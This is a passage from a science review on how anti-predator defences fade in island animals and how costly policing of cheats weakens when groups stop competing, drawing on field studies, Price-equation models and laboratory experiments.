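A common measure is flight initiation distance, which is how close a predator gets before its prey runs. Researchers usually stand in for the predator, walking towards the animal at a steady pace. Running too late can be fatal, but running too early wastes energy and takes time from feeding and mating. Where predators are rare, running early takes as much energy and time as ever but brings less benefit, so selection should shorten the distance.

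Vigilance is the time an animal spends looking around instead of feeding. Animals in large groups usually look around less because others are watching too, which biologists call the group-size effect. Animals that have lost this effect may still look around a good deal, but how much they do so no longer depends on group size.

To test whether prey recognise predators, researchers also show them stuffed specimens, play recorded calls or leave scents near food. If an animal leaves food uneaten beside a piece of fox tail but not beside clean cotton wool, it has presumably recognised a danger.

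All of these measures can differ between an island and the mainland even if selection has changed nothing. Animals that often meet harmless people habituate and let them come closer. Young animals that have never met a predator may not have learned to fear it. An island population may also descend from a few colonists that happened to be bold. This founder effect, a form of drift, can make a population tame from its first generation. Prey without predators also often become crowded, and hungry animals may stop watching in order to eat. *How to behave when marooned*, a review of island behaviour, lists the causes that researchers have proposed for dozens of such differences, but warns that the researchers did not necessarily demonstrate them.

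One remedy is to rear young from both populations in the same conditions, without predators. Any difference that remains is probably inherited. But most of the island evidence comes from wild animals measured where they grew up.

### Wallabies, lizards and quolls

Blumstein and Daniel (2005), in *The loss of anti-predator behaviour following isolation on islands*, compared kangaroos and wallabies on islands and on the Australian mainland. The island animals were less vigilant and had lost their group-size effects, but they didn't let people come any closer than the mainland animals did. The study could not show that the absence of predators, rather than something else about island life, caused the differences. Blumstein (2006), in *The Multipredator Hypothesis and the Evolutionary Persistence of Antipredator Behavior*, named founder effects as one possible cause. Another possibility is that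 island life changes how much a defence burdens an animal.

A single species with a known history gives a clearer comparison. *A Test of the Multi-Predator Hypothesis* (Blumstein, Daniel and Springett, 2004) examines tammar wallabies, marsupials about the size of a cat, on Kawau Island in New Zealand, where almost nothing hunts them. People had brought their ancestors there from South Australia about 130 years before the study. The mainland population that supplied the founders has died out, so the researchers compared the Kawau wallabies with three other Australian populations, all of which still had predators of some kind. They filmed 442 wallabies feeding at night, including 61 in New Zealand. In all three Australian populations, wallabies with more neighbours within ten metres fed more and looked around less. In New Zealand, the number of neighbours made no detectable difference.

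The loss is probable but not certain. A direct test for differences among the four populations fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052 for feeding and p = 0.058 for vigilance). New Zealand also had the smallest sample, because a poisoning campaign had recently reduced the number of wallabies there.

The team then captured 15 wallabies on Kawau. While each one ate, a cart rolled out from behind a curtain carrying a stuffed cat, fox or wallaby, or a foam model of the thylacine, an extinct marsupial predator. Only the thylacine made them move about significantly more than an empty cart did. It was also the largest object, so Blumstein and colleagues suspected that the wallabies were reacting to size. By contrast, wallabies from Kangaroo Island, off South Australia, had recognised both the fox and the cat in an earlier study, although their population had lived without mammalian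 predators for 9,500 years.

At the rates given earlier for a single gene, neutral mutations would take far longer than 130 years to ruin a behaviour. The remaining explanations are selection among existing variants, a founder effect, or lack of experience. Blumstein and colleagues inferred from the speed of the loss that the defences must be costly. This inference holds only if the first wallabies on Kawau had normal defences, which the researchers had to assume, and if the change was genetic.

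Tameness is widespread among island lizards. *Island tameness* (Cooper, Pyron and Garland, 2014) compared flight distances for 66 lizard species from five continents and many islands, excluding populations that were used to people. Island species let a person come closer before fleeing than mainland species did, and the effect grew with distance from the mainland. Among the 25 island species, distance from the mainland, body size and the speed of the approaching person together accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in flight distance. Closely related species were no more alike in flight distance than distant relatives, so the pattern doesn't come from a few tame families that colonised islands. But remoteness was only a proxy for a lack of predators, and such data can't separate inherited from learned tameness.

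Rising seas broke up a large island in the Aegean and left its wall lizards in many separate populations, each with its own subset of the original predators. In *Evolution of antipredator behavior in an island lizard species, Podarcis erhardii*, Brock, Bednekoff and colleagues (2014) recorded which predators were present at each site and how close a person could get before the lizards fled. The same person, always in the same clothes, walked up to 913 lizards on 37 islands and at one site on the Greek mainland. By the published site averages, lizards fled when the person was about 2.4 metres away at the five sites with all six categories of predator, and about 1.5 metres away on the eight islets with none. Predatory birds and mammals had the largest effects on this distance.

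Brock and colleagues also tested the effect of time on 17 islands that had split directly from larger, predator-rich ones. Lizards that had been isolated for longer let people come closer, and the length of isolation accounted for 20 per cent of the variation in flight distance. The researchers acknowledge that the extreme cases drive this result. Lizards fled at 2.7 metres on Mando, which had separated only four years earlier, and at 1 metre on Chtenia, which had been separate for about 450,000 years. Without these two islands, the published averages give a figure of only about 1 per cent. Including isolation time did improve the fit of a model that also accounted for present predators, but the evidence for a gradual decline over thousands of years is thin. On the predator-free islet of Mikri Vigla, isolated for about 6,100 years, the seven lizards measured still fled at 2.6 metres on average.

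The same lizards can shed their tails to distract an attacker. The team squeezed each tail with calipers for 15 seconds and recorded whether it came off. The share of lizards that dropped their tails rose steadily with the number of predator types on their island, and the length of time the island had been isolated explained none of the remaining variation. In the wild, however, 85 per cent of lizards on islands without predators were missing their tails, compared with 67 per cent elsewhere. Lizards also lose tails when they fight one another, so a count of missing tails would have wrongly suggested that lizards on predator-free islands shed their tails most readily.

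The best evidence that a population can quickly lose an inherited fear of predators comes from the northern quoll, a small spotted marsupial carnivore. In 2003, conservationists moved some quolls to an Australian island without cats or dingoes to save them from poisonous cane toads. Jolly, Webb and Phillips (2018) tested their descendants 13 generations later (covered in The Scientist as *After Relocation, an Endangered Species Stops Avoiding Predator Scents*). Mainland quolls and their captive-born offspring avoided the scents of cats and dingoes, but island quolls and their captive-born offspring did not. None of the captive-born animals had met a predator, so a difference in experience can't explain the result, though a founder effect could explain at least part of it.

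### Defences that outlast their predators

Other populations have kept some defences for far longer. California ground squirrels in some places have lived without rattlesnakes for an estimated 70,000 years or more. They still recognise a rattlesnake and investigate it warily, but they have lost nearly all of their resistance to its venom. Both defences stopped being useful against rattlesnakes at the same time, so elapsed time can't explain why only one survived. Resistance may have faded because a squirrel has to keep making the blood proteins that neutralise venom whether or not a snake ever bites it, while recognising a snake takes little time or energy until one appears. The squirrels also still meet less dangerous snakes and predatory birds and mammals, so their wariness may still have some use.

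Pronghorn, the antelope-like animals of North America, are still fast enough to outrun large predators that died out in the Pleistocene. Blumstein points out that mammals still hunt them occasionally and that golden eagles probably do too. Galápagos finches on an island without predators retain rudimentary responses to snakes and hawks, but nobody knows when the finches arrived there or how much the responses reduce their fitness. Quokkas, small relatives of the kangaroo, still adjust their feeding to the size of their group on an island where they have faced no serious predator for up to 7,000 years.

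It is less surprising when defences persist over shorter periods. Researchers found no change in the defences of delicate skinks, small Australian lizards, after about 40 generations of relaxed predation. Neutral mutations would hardly have begun to accumulate by then, so the result mainly suggests that selection against the defences was weak. It also shows that not every species loses its defences as quickly as quolls did.

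Guppies in one experiment evolved greater resistance to a harmful parasitic worm after it was removed, although relaxed selection should have reduced their resistance. Dargent and colleagues (2013) studied guppies that researchers had rid of the worm and introduced to four natural streams. The team bred descendants of the fourth and eighth generations in the laboratory for two more generations, to remove the effects of the streams themselves, and then infected the fish to test their resistance. The researchers' leading explanation for the increase was pleiotropy. Guppies in new streams quickly evolve a different pace of growth and reproduction, and the genes behind that change may also improve resistance, in which case selection on growth and reproduction would have favoured resistance indirectly.

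### Moose that relearned to fear wolves

Plastic loss, where only the trigger for a defence is missing, can look exactly like evolved tameness. Moose around Yellowstone in the United States had lived without wolves for decades and took little notice of their howls. Berger, Swenson and Persson (2001) reported in *Recolonizing carnivores and naive prey* that when wolves returned, mothers that lost calves to them became extremely sensitive to howling. Because this change happened within individual mothers' lifetimes, it can't have been evolutionary. The moose had kept the capacity to fear wolves and lacked only the experience that activates it.

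Defences that depend on experience can disappear in the first generation without predators and return in the first generation with them. Blumstein and colleagues contrast these with defences that develop without experience, which may last for tens or hundreds of thousands of years but may never return once evolution has removed them. Many defences combine both. Kangaroo Island wallabies, for example, recognise a fox the first time they see one, and training makes them respond more strongly.

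The ability to relearn a defence doesn't protect animals that are killed before they can do so. When brown bears returned to Scandinavia, they killed inexperienced adult moose at unusually high rates. Animals can relearn only if they survive an attack or witness one. The Yellowstone mothers could learn because the wolves killed their calves but not them.

Some other cases of island tameness are probably plastic as well. In Blumstein and Daniel's *Foraging behavior of three Tasmanian macropodid marsupials* (2003), kangaroos and wallabies that had spent 30 years on an island without predators let people come closer than animals elsewhere in Tasmania did. Thirty years is only a few generations, and habituation or lack of experience could easily have produced the difference.

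### Can one predator preserve the whole set?

Kangaroo Island has had no native mammalian predators for 9,500 years, but it still has wedge-tailed eagles. Kawau has no eagles, and its wallabies lost much of their ability to recognise predators within 130 years. This contrast is the main support for the multipredator hypothesis, Blumstein's proposal that one remaining predator can preserve defences against others that have gone.

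Blumstein started from the observation that defences against different predators share parts. To escape either a fox or an eagle, an animal must watch for danger, become alarmed and act. If only one of these predators remained, it would therefore keep all of these abilities under selection, a case of buttressing pleiotropy. Blumstein also proposed genetic linkage, in which genes lie close together on a chromosome and animals tend to inherit them as a block. Selection might favour such blocks because some defences work only in combination. For example, camouflage hides a fawn only if it stays still.

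He excluded defences that burden an animal much more than the others, such as armour, because selection tends to break their genetic links to other defences once they are no longer useful. Stickleback populations quickly lose their armour when predatory fish are gone, even where birds still hunt them.

Blumstein and colleagues themselves raised another possible explanation for the wallaby evidence. Eagle attacks may keep each generation of wallabies wary and so make them quicker to fear other animals. If so, the eagles maintain the behaviour through experience rather than through selection on shared genes. Similarly, squirrel monkeys that grew up with live insects to eat were afraid of snakes the first time they saw one, while monkeys raised without live food were not.

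A more recent test comes from Western Australia, where conservation managers keep woylies, small endangered relatives of the kangaroo, in reserves fenced against foxes and cats. The Perup reserve has no mammalian predators, but Dryandra still has the chuditch, a native marsupial carnivore that hunts woylies. In *Sustained predation pressure may prevent the loss of anti-predator traits*, Harrison, Phillips and colleagues (2024) compared the woylies in each reserve with those outside it.

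| | Perup, inside | Perup region, outside | Dryandra, inside | Dryandra, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammalian predators | none | chuditch, foxes, cats | chuditch | chuditch, foxes, cats |
| Mean weight | 1,225 g | 1,440 g | 1,120 g | 1,185 g |
| Mean agitation score when handled | 5.57 | 7.45 | 5.05 | 5.10 |
| Mothers that ejected their young | 0 of 52 | 9 of 53 | 2 of 23 | 6 of 78 |

A frightened woylie mother may throw the joey from her pouch, which distracts the predator while she escapes. None of the mothers inside Perup threw their joeys. The woylies there also ate every peanut the researchers put out, even next to fox scent. At Dryandra, the animals inside and outside the fence differed little.

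Because the study compared only two reserves, something other than the chuditch could explain the contrast. Dryandra is more than twice as large as Perup, which may reduce competition for food, and it was seven years old when Perup was eleven. Harrison and colleagues argue that defences at Perup had declined at a roughly constant rate since its early years, so a similar decline at Dryandra should have been visible after seven years. They couldn't tell whether defences at Perup had declined because the woylies had evolved or because they lacked experience with predators.

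The result also counts against the broadest form of the hypothesis. Birds and reptiles that hunt woylies were present in both reserves, so if any predator were enough, the woylies at Perup should have kept their defences. Harrison and colleagues suggest that prey need different responses to mammals than to birds or reptiles, so perhaps the remaining predator must hunt in a similar way to the missing one. But that would make it harder to explain how eagles could have preserved the fear of foxes on Kangaroo Island. The hypothesis also has trouble explaining quokkas, which kept their group-size effect with hardly any predators.

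Island prey that still face some predators may keep a defence only in part. *What Need for Speed?* reports that lizards sprint slowest on islands without predators, faster where there are predators other than mammals, and fastest where there are mammalian predators. Aegean lizards also flee at greater distances where there are more types of predator. Neither comparison can show how much of the difference is inherited.

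### What predicts whether a defence will last

Cost is the best-supported explanation for which defences fade. Sticklebacks quickly lose armour that takes resources away from reproduction, and ground squirrels have lost their venom resistance while keeping less costly defensive behaviour. In a computer simulation Blumstein describes, based on kangaroos and wallabies, the cost of escaping affected the persistence of defences more than the presence of predators did. But biologists have measured few of these costs directly. If they infer from a behaviour's disappearance that it was costly, they can't use that cost to explain why it disappeared.

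Defences that serve other functions are plausibly more likely to persist, though there is less direct evidence for this. Looking out for predators also lets an animal see rivals and mates, so it has reason to keep looking around after the predators have gone. A highly specialised response should fade more easily. Pied flycatchers, for instance, recognise the shrike, one of their enemies, by the dark band across its eye, an ability of little use where there are no shrikes. However, biologists find it hard to rank behaviours by how specialised they are. Blumstein also predicted that the genes for different defences would lie close together, but the genetic evidence to test this was lacking when he wrote in 2006.

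Plasticity predicts how fast a defence can disappear and whether it can come back. The moose lost and regained theirs within one lifetime. But rapid loss doesn't show that a population still has the capacity for the defence. The quolls lost their aversion to predators in 13 generations, and their captive-born young did not recover it under the same conditions in which mainland young showed it.

Time on an island alone predicts very little about whether a defence persists. Quolls lost a defence in 13 generations, while wallabies that still faced eagles kept the same defence for 9,500 years. Time should eventually matter for a defence that does not reduce fitness and shares no genes with a useful trait. But most of the island populations are too young for neutral decay to have gone far, and few researchers have studied a defence that meets both conditions.

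## Why policing weakens when groups stop competing

A group member that stops cooperating leaves the others worse off, but it saves effort and still benefits from what they contribute. Selection within the group therefore acts against cooperation even while the group depends on it. Selection does not act against eyes in this way. In a sunlit stream, each fish with working eyes leaves more offspring because it can see, and when a cavefish loses its eyes, the fish around it are no worse off.

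In Lahti and colleagues' picture of selection as a set of arrows, competition between groups favors a cooperative trait while competition within them opposes it. If groups stop competing, the arrow against cooperation remains at full strength. Some yeast cells, for example, contain mitochondria with shortened genomes, which replicate faster than complete ones. Frank (2011) notes in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* that the shortened genomes can spread inside a cell even though they reduce the fitness of the yeast. Competition among yeast cells selects against them.

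Policing is vulnerable for the same reason. An individual that polices its neighbours pays the cost itself, while the whole group shares the benefit.

### Selection between groups and within them

An equation devised by the geneticist George Price separates the two effects:

w̄ Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(w Δp)

Here p is the share of cooperators in a group, w is the average fitness of its members, and w̄ and p̄ are the averages of w and p over the whole population. The covariance, Cov(w, p), is positive if groups with more cooperators have higher fitness. The expectation, E(w Δp), averages the changes in p within groups, giving more weight to groups that leave more offspring. *The Price Equation Program* interprets the covariance as the change due to selection between groups and the expectation as the change due to selection among individuals within them. Mutation within groups also contributes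 to the expectation.

In this example, everyone has a basic fitness of 1 and gains 0.5 times the share of cooperators in their group, while cooperating lowers fitness by 0.05. The table compares two groups of equal size with a single group that has the same overall share of cooperators.

| | Group A | Group B | A and B together | Single group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators before | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
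| Fitness of a cooperator | 1.35 | 1.05 | 1.29 on average | 1.20 |
| Fitness of a cheat | 1.40 | 1.10 | 1.16 on average | 1.25 |
| Average fitness | 1.36 | 1.09 | 1.225 | 1.225 |
| Cooperators after | 79.4% | 19.3% | 52.7% | 49.0% |

Cheats do better than cooperators in both A and B, so the share of cooperators falls in both. Their overall share still rises because most cooperators live in A, which grows faster. In Price's terms, the covariance is 0.0405 and the within-group term is −0.008. They add up to 0.0325, and dividing by the average fitness of 1.225 gives the rise of 2.7 percentage points. The covariance is zero for the single group because it has no other group to outgrow. Its within-group term is −0.0125, and the share of cooperators falls by 1 percentage point.

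The gain in A and B is also temporary. If the two groups keep growing without exchanging members, the overall share of cooperators peaks at about 68 per cent after 12 generations. By then A makes up 94 per cent of the population, and the decline in cooperators' share within A outweighs any further gain from A outgrowing B. Selection between groups removes the differences it acts on unless something renews them, for instance if a few individuals at a time found new groups. In the experiment reported in *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation*, sorting microbes into nearly uniform groups raised the covariance and kept the within-group loss small.

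A group that has outlasted all its competitors is in the same position as the single group. At the rates in the example, its share of cooperators falls from 50 to 10 per cent in about 50 generations, and its average fitness falls from 1.225 to 1.045. The decline in fitness does not slow the spread of cheats, because it harms cooperators and cheats equally.

### How selfish the members become

Members of real groups often cooperate to some degree rather than all or nothing. Frank (2024), in *Natural selection at multiple scales*, describes this with a short model of the tragedy of the commons, in which individuals gain by overusing a resource that they share. Let z be an individual's selfishness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and z̄ the average selfishness in its group. The individual's fitness is

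w = (z/z̄)(1 − z̄)

The ratio z/z̄ is the individual's share of what the group produces, and 1 − z̄ is how much the group produces. When an individual is more selfish, it gets a larger share, but the group produces less.

Individuals who are more selfish than average may also tend to live in groups that are more selfish than average. Let r be the amount by which z̄ increases for each unit of increase in z, when we compare individuals across the whole population. The effect of a little more selfishness on fitness is then

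dw/dz = (1 − z̄)/z̄ − r z/z̄²

At equilibrium this is zero and everyone has the same selfishness, z*. Substituting z* for both z and z̄ gives (1 − z*)/z* = r/z*, and therefore

z* = 1 − r

The quantity r is relatedness, and it also equals the share of the total variation in selfishness that lies between groups rather than within them. We can therefore say either that relatives restrain themselves for one another's sake or that selection between groups is stronger when groups differ more. *Price's equation made clear* argues that kin selection and group selection are two descriptions of the same process, and that the decades of dispute between their supporters largely lacked substance.

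Relatedness depends on how similar group members are compared with their competitors. Two sisters are more alike than two random members of a large population, but if they compete only with their other sisters, that similarity no longer favours cooperation. With a single group, the group's average selfishness, z̄, is the same for everyone, so there is no variation between groups and relatedness is zero. The level of selfishness at equilibrium, z*, is then 1, which means selection favours more selfishness until the group produces nothing.

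In a population of many small groups, each with n unrelated members, relatedness (r) within a group is 1/n rather than zero because each individual contributes to its own group's average. This gives individuals a small incentive for restraint. The incentive disappears when only one group remains, because the damage an individual does to the group then falls equally on all its competitors.

Competition between groups may also become rare without stopping. Frank's 2024 paper handles this by raising the group's success to a power s, the frequency of competition between groups relative to competition within them. The equilibrium becomes

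z* = (1 − r)/(1 − r + rs)

| Relatedness r | s = 1 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.01 | s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 1 |

Groups of close relatives can remain cooperative with far less competition between groups, but at any relatedness below 1, selfishness approaches its maximum as s approaches zero. These results are equilibria, so they don't show how long selection takes to reach them. They also assume that restraint makes the group more productive. If members' behavior doesn't affect the group's output, selfishness increases even among close relatives.

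### When costly policing spreads

Frank added policing to this model in his 1995 paper. Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives a version in which an individual's fitness is the product of three factors:

w = (1 − ca) × [ā + (1 − ā)z/z̄] × [1 − (1 − ā)z̄]

- 1 − ca is what the individual has left after paying for its own policing effort a, at a cost of c per unit.
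- ā + (1 − ā)z/z̄ is its share of the group's resources. Policing divides a fraction ā of them equally and leaves the rest open to competition.
- 1 − (1 − ā)z̄ is the success of the group, which falls only with the selfishness that policing fails to suppress.

In a population without policing, an individual that starts to police a little loses a fraction c of its fitness per unit of effort. Its group has r units more policing on average, and each of these raises the group's success by a fraction z̄/(1 − z̄). At the equilibrium z* = 1 − r, that fraction is (1 − r)/r. The benefit is therefore r × (1 − r)/r = 1 − r, and policing spreads if

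c < 1 − r

Among full siblings, for whom r is one half, policing spreads if it reduces an individual's fitness by less than half. Among half-siblings, for whom r is one quarter, the limit is three quarters. Among very close relatives, policing spreads only if the reduction is small, because they already restrain themselves.

The condition favors policing most as relatedness approaches zero, but it applies only to groups that still compete, so it does not extend to a single group. When relatedness is very low, selfishness has nearly ruined every group, and a small absolute improvement is a large proportional one. A group that polices slightly more than the others therefore does much better than they do. In a single group, individuals who police and individuals who don't share the improvement equally, and they differ only in the cost of policing. In the derivation, the benefit is r × z̄/(1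 − z̄), which is zero when relatedness (r) is zero and selfishness (z̄) is below 1.

El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010), in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*, questioned another of the model's assumptions, that policing removes a fraction of an individual's fitness. This makes the absolute loss small wherever selfishness has made everyone's fitness low. When they dropped this assumption, selection favoured policing only at intermediate relatedness. We can see why by subtracting a fixed amount ca in Frank's equation instead of multiplying by 1 − ca. Policing then spreads only if c < r(1 − r), where r is relatedness. With c = 0.1, relatedness must lie between about 0.11 and 0.89, and at zero relatedness policing never spreads.

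In *The evolution of competition and policing*, Brandvain and Wade (2007) calculated selection within and between groups separately, using explicit genes in families of full and half siblings. Within families, selection always reduced costly policing. Selection between families generally favoured it, and for a given level of competition was about twice as strong with full siblings as with half-siblings. Policing thus responds to relatedness much as altruism does. Biologists had often expected lower relatedness to favour policing, because less related groups become more competitive and so benefit more from it.

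Brandvain and Wade also considered policing that doesn't reduce the fitness of the members who do it. Selection within groups doesn't affect such policing, so only selection between groups maintains it. If the groups stopped competing, it would become useless, like the unused functions of Lenski's bacteria, and mutations would gradually disable it. Policing that does reduce fitness would decline sooner, because selection would favour members who police less.

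Their results also give a reason not to treat Frank's equilibria as forecasts. Many mixtures of police and non-police, or of more and less competitive types, were stable until a suitable new mutation arose. Reaching the final equilibrium could take on the order of 1/μ² generations, where μ is the mutation rate, or about a trillion generations if μ is one in a million.

### When policing works and cheats become rare

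Policing becomes less valuable as it reduces selfishness. In Frank's equation, introducing a small amount of policing raises the group's success at a rate of 100 per cent per unit of effort when average selfishness is 0.5, but only about 5 per cent when average selfishness is 0.05. If policing still takes as much effort when selfishness is low, as continuous inspection might, selection between groups may no longer be strong enough to maintain it.

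Punishment can become less of a burden to the punisher as well as less useful. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, started from evidence that people punish non-cooperators even in encounters that will not recur. This was puzzling because earlier models suggested that altruism among unrelated individuals is stable only in small groups. Boyd and colleagues argued that cooperating is the same burden whether cheats are common or rare, whereas punishing is a burden only when there is someone to punish. Once cheats are rare, punishers do barely worse than cooperators who never punish. Even weak selection between groups can then preserve punishment, which keeps the cheats rare.

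El Mouden and colleagues likewise found that policing persists more readily than it first spreads. A group could therefore keep policing under conditions in which it would not have evolved. They also found that large groups and more intense competition among relatives made it harder for policing to evolve.

Punishment remains vulnerable to second-order free riders, who cooperate but leave the punishing to others and so benefit from an orderly group without losing fitness to maintain it. Frank's 2003 paper examined this with a model of ostracism, in which cooperators can expel cheats after one round of interaction and benefit from a better group in the next. As in Boyd and colleagues' argument, punishers lose fitness in proportion to the number of cheats. They recover some of this loss through the future success of their group, by an amount that depends on relatedness. The amount can be large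 in families but is small in randomly formed groups, where relatedness is only 1/n for a group of n members. In a single group, relatedness is zero, and nothing in the model offsets the advantage of second-order free riders.

The decline can be slow and hard to notice. Suppose a large single group consists entirely of cooperators who punish cheats. Cooperating lowers a member's fitness by 0.05, and punishing lowers it by 0.05 times the share of cheats. A cheat loses 0.2 if everyone punishes and proportionally less if fewer do, so cheating is a disadvantage as long as more than a quarter of members punish. Each generation, mutation turns one cooperator in 1,000 into a cheat.

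At first, a cheat is 0.15 worse off than a cooperator. Frank (2011) derives the standard result that a harmful mutation settles at a frequency equal to its mutation rate divided by its disadvantage. Here that frequency is 0.001/0.15, or about 0.7 per cent of the group. With so few cheats, punishing makes an individual only about 0.0003 worse off, 150 times less than cooperating does. If groups competed, a slight advantage for groups with more punishers could make up for this loss, but in a single group, second-order free riders, who cooperate but do not punish, slowly increase.

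Mutation speeds up the loss of punishers. If it also disables punishing in one member in 1,000 each generation, it initially reduces their number faster than selection does. Together, mutation and selection reduce the punishers to a quarter of the group in roughly 850 generations. For the first 700, cheats make up no more than about 3 per cent of the group, so anyone who counted only cheats would see little sign of the decline in punishing. Once fewer than a quarter of the members punish, cheating becomes advantageous and cheats spread quickly.

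How much damage follows depends partly on how selfish the members became under policing. If competitive traits do not themselves reduce fitness, Frank's policing model predicts that they increase under policing, because an individual needs more of them to gain any advantage. With relatedness at 0.25, equilibrium selfishness rises from 0.75 without policing to nearly 3 when policing is almost complete. An unpoliced group could not survive with members that selfish. Frank compares them to a deep-sea fish, whose internal pressure is harmless at depth but bursts it at the surface. But if competitive traits do reduce fitness, they decline under thorough policing because they bring little advantage. A group that later lost its policing would start with less selfish members.

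A collective can survive losing some of its policing. According to Ågren and colleagues, the alpine plant *Arabis alpina* seems to have lost effective control over one class of self-copying DNA. Such elements have now left more DNA in its genome than related species have in their entire genomes, yet the plant survives. This does not show that a lack of competition between plants caused the loss.

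These models also assume that everyone benefits equally from policing. Policing can persist in a single group if the individuals who do it gain more than their neighbours. Frank (2003) notes that strong or well-resourced individuals may take over most of the policing, because it reduces their fitness by a smaller fraction and they gain more if they control most of the group's reproduction. A dominant member could therefore benefit from suppressing its competitors even if the group had no rivals. However, this policing would serve the dominant member's own reproduction and might not benefit the group.

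### If the members stay identical

A lack of competition between groups does not by itself cause cooperation to decay. If every member of a single group cooperates and passes on the trait unchanged, the share of cooperators stays at 100 per cent. The within-group term of the Price equation is then zero, as the covariance already was. In the worked example, this term is −0.05p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 1.

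The result z* = 1 − r doesn't apply to such a group, because relatedness is the share of variation that lies between groups, and here there is no variation. The members keep whatever selfishness they already have. If a mutation makes one of them more selfish, all the variation lies within the group, relatedness is zero, and selection favours the mutant.

The accuracy of copying therefore determines how long cooperation lasts. In a group of 10,000 clones where each new member has a one-in-a-million chance of being a cheat, a cheat arises about once every 100 generations. With the costs and benefits of the worked example, it has a fitness advantage of about 3.4 per cent, which gives it roughly a 7 per cent chance of escaping early loss. On average, it would take about 1,450 generations for a cheat to arise that goes on to take over. If copying were 100 times as accurate, the wait would be 100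 times as long. The same reasoning applies to copies of an AI system, because exact copies have no differences for selection to act on.

The differences must also be heritable. Members may cooperate to different degrees because of their age or position in the group, but if their offspring don't inherit those differences, the within-group term stays at zero.

Even members with heritable differences cannot outcompete one another if the group gives them all the same chance of reproducing. Sexual organisms do this with their chromosomes when they make eggs and sperm, since each chromosome in a pair normally has an equal chance of ending up in any one egg or sperm. A gene can then increase its own success only by increasing the organism's. Some genes nevertheless raise their own chance of being passed on, which biologists call meiotic drive. Equal chances protect cooperation only as long as something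 maintains them, and mutations can damage the genes that do so.

Having identical members protects a single group from cheats but also prevents selection from improving it. *The purpose of adaptation* gives a theorem that, without selection within groups, natural selection raises average group fitness by an amount equal to the genetic variance in fitness between groups. With only one group, that variance is zero. If all the members inherited the same flaw in their policing, selection could remove it only if a member without the flaw appeared and did better than the rest.

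## Experiments that weakened selection between groups

To test whether cooperation declines when groups stop competing, experimenters can prevent a group's success from affecting how many groups descend from it. The simplest way is to let every group found exactly one new group, whether it thrives or not. Other experiments have mixed the members of different groups or removed whatever made cooperation worthwhile. Nearly all the experiments measured cooperation, and only the work on soybeans tested whether policing had weakened.

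### Flour beetles

The red flour beetle, *Tribolium castaneum*, eats the eggs and pupae of its own species. A cannibal gets extra food and removes competitors, but a container full of cannibals produces few adults. In 1976 Michael Wade published an experiment that separated selection within beetle populations from selection between them. He founded each population with 16 adults and counted the adults after 37 days. In one treatment he took the next founders from the largest populations, and in another from the smallest. In the control treatment every population founded one successor regardless of its size, so selection could act only within populations.

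Over nine rounds, or about eleven months, the control populations shrank from an average of more than 200 adults to about 50. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that by then the populations selected for large size averaged 178 adults and those selected for small size averaged 20. Group selection for large size therefore seems mostly to have prevented a decline rather than produced an increase. Wade traced part of the difference between treatments to changes in cannibalism, fecundity, body weight and development speed.

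Nine generations are too few for new mutations to matter much, and drift would have enlarged some control populations while shrinking others. Inbreeding is a more serious alternative explanation to selection within populations. With 16 founders per round, a population loses about 1/32 of its genetic variation each time, or about a quarter over nine rounds, and inbred animals often reproduce poorly. The populations selected for large size went through the same bottlenecks and stayed large, so inbreeding can't explain the whole difference. It may explain part of it, because Wade, by choosing large populations, would have discarded those that inbreeding had harmed most.

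Population size is also only loosely a cooperative trait. Cannibalism reduces it, but so does low fecundity, which benefits nobody. Wade also hadn't first selected the control lines for large size, so their decline doesn't show how long a trait produced by group selection lasts once that selection stops. He took up that question in *Changes in Group-Selected Traits that Occur when Group Selection is Relaxed* (1984).

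Most laboratory work has imposed group selection rather than removed it. Goodnight (2005) listed twelve such studies in *Multilevel selection*, and all found a significant response. In one of his own studies, he kept two species of flour beetle together and selected whole communities for population size or for how many beetles emigrated. When he separated the species, the differences between the selected lines disappeared. Pairing a selected species with an unselected strain of the other restored the differences in emigration but not those in population size. A trait produced by group selection may therefore depend on a particular combination of partners, and breaking up that combination can eliminate the trait immediately, without selection or drift.

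Other animals don't always respond to group selection as readily as beetles. Bashey and Lively (2009), in *Group selection on population size affects life-history patterns in the entomopathogenic nematode*, infected caterpillars with about 15 parasitic worms each and bred from the caterpillars that released the most or the fewest young worms. They ran three experiments of four rounds each, and only one produced a lasting difference. The other two included lines from randomly chosen caterpillars, which never differed from the selected lines. Since group selection had no lasting effect in those two, they can't show what happens when it stops.

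Bashey and Lively describe chicken breeding programmes that instead introduced selection between groups, choosing whole groups of hens by their total egg production. This increased egg laying and reduced harmful competition within groups. The hens became less aggressive, so farmers no longer needed to trim their beaks.

### Defective mitochondria in yeast and worms

Like yeast, animals can carry shortened mitochondrial genomes that spread inside a cell while harming it. Cells can remove faulty mitochondria, but *Friend turned foe* (2024), a study of nematode worms, explains why selection inside a cell often fails to eliminate the defective genomes. These genomes share the cell with working ones, and the energy shortage they cause can affect both equally.

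Yeast can survive without working mitochondria, but where there is oxygen it grows more slowly than normal yeast. *A positive role for yeast extrachromosomal rDNA circles?* reports that cells with defective mitochondria arise at a frequency of about 1 per cent but seem to be rare in nature because of this slower growth. When such cells mate with normal ones, however, the most aggressive kinds of defective genome can take over in all the offspring.

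Taylor, Zeyl and Cooke (2002), in *Conflicting levels of selection in the accumulation of mitochondrial defects in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, weakened competition among yeast cells by keeping some populations small. Defective mitochondrial genomes spread in the small populations, while selection among cells limited their spread in large ones. The main weakness of this method is that small populations also experience more drift. But drift alone would not consistently favour the defective genomes, so their spread suggests that they have an advantage inside the cell.

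In *Nutrient status shapes selfish mitochondrial genome dynamics across different levels of selection*, Gitschlag and colleagues (2020) measured the same conflict in the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*. The share of defective genomes rose steadily as a worm developed, but worms carrying them did worse in competition with worms that lacked them. Food affected both levels of selection. Well-fed worms made more mitochondrial DNA in their developing reproductive tissue, which gave the defective genomes more chances to multiply. A protein that helps worms cope with hunger also kept food shortages from strengthening selection against carriers. A host that copes well with hardship can therefore tolerate more defective genomes, because they reduce its fitness less.

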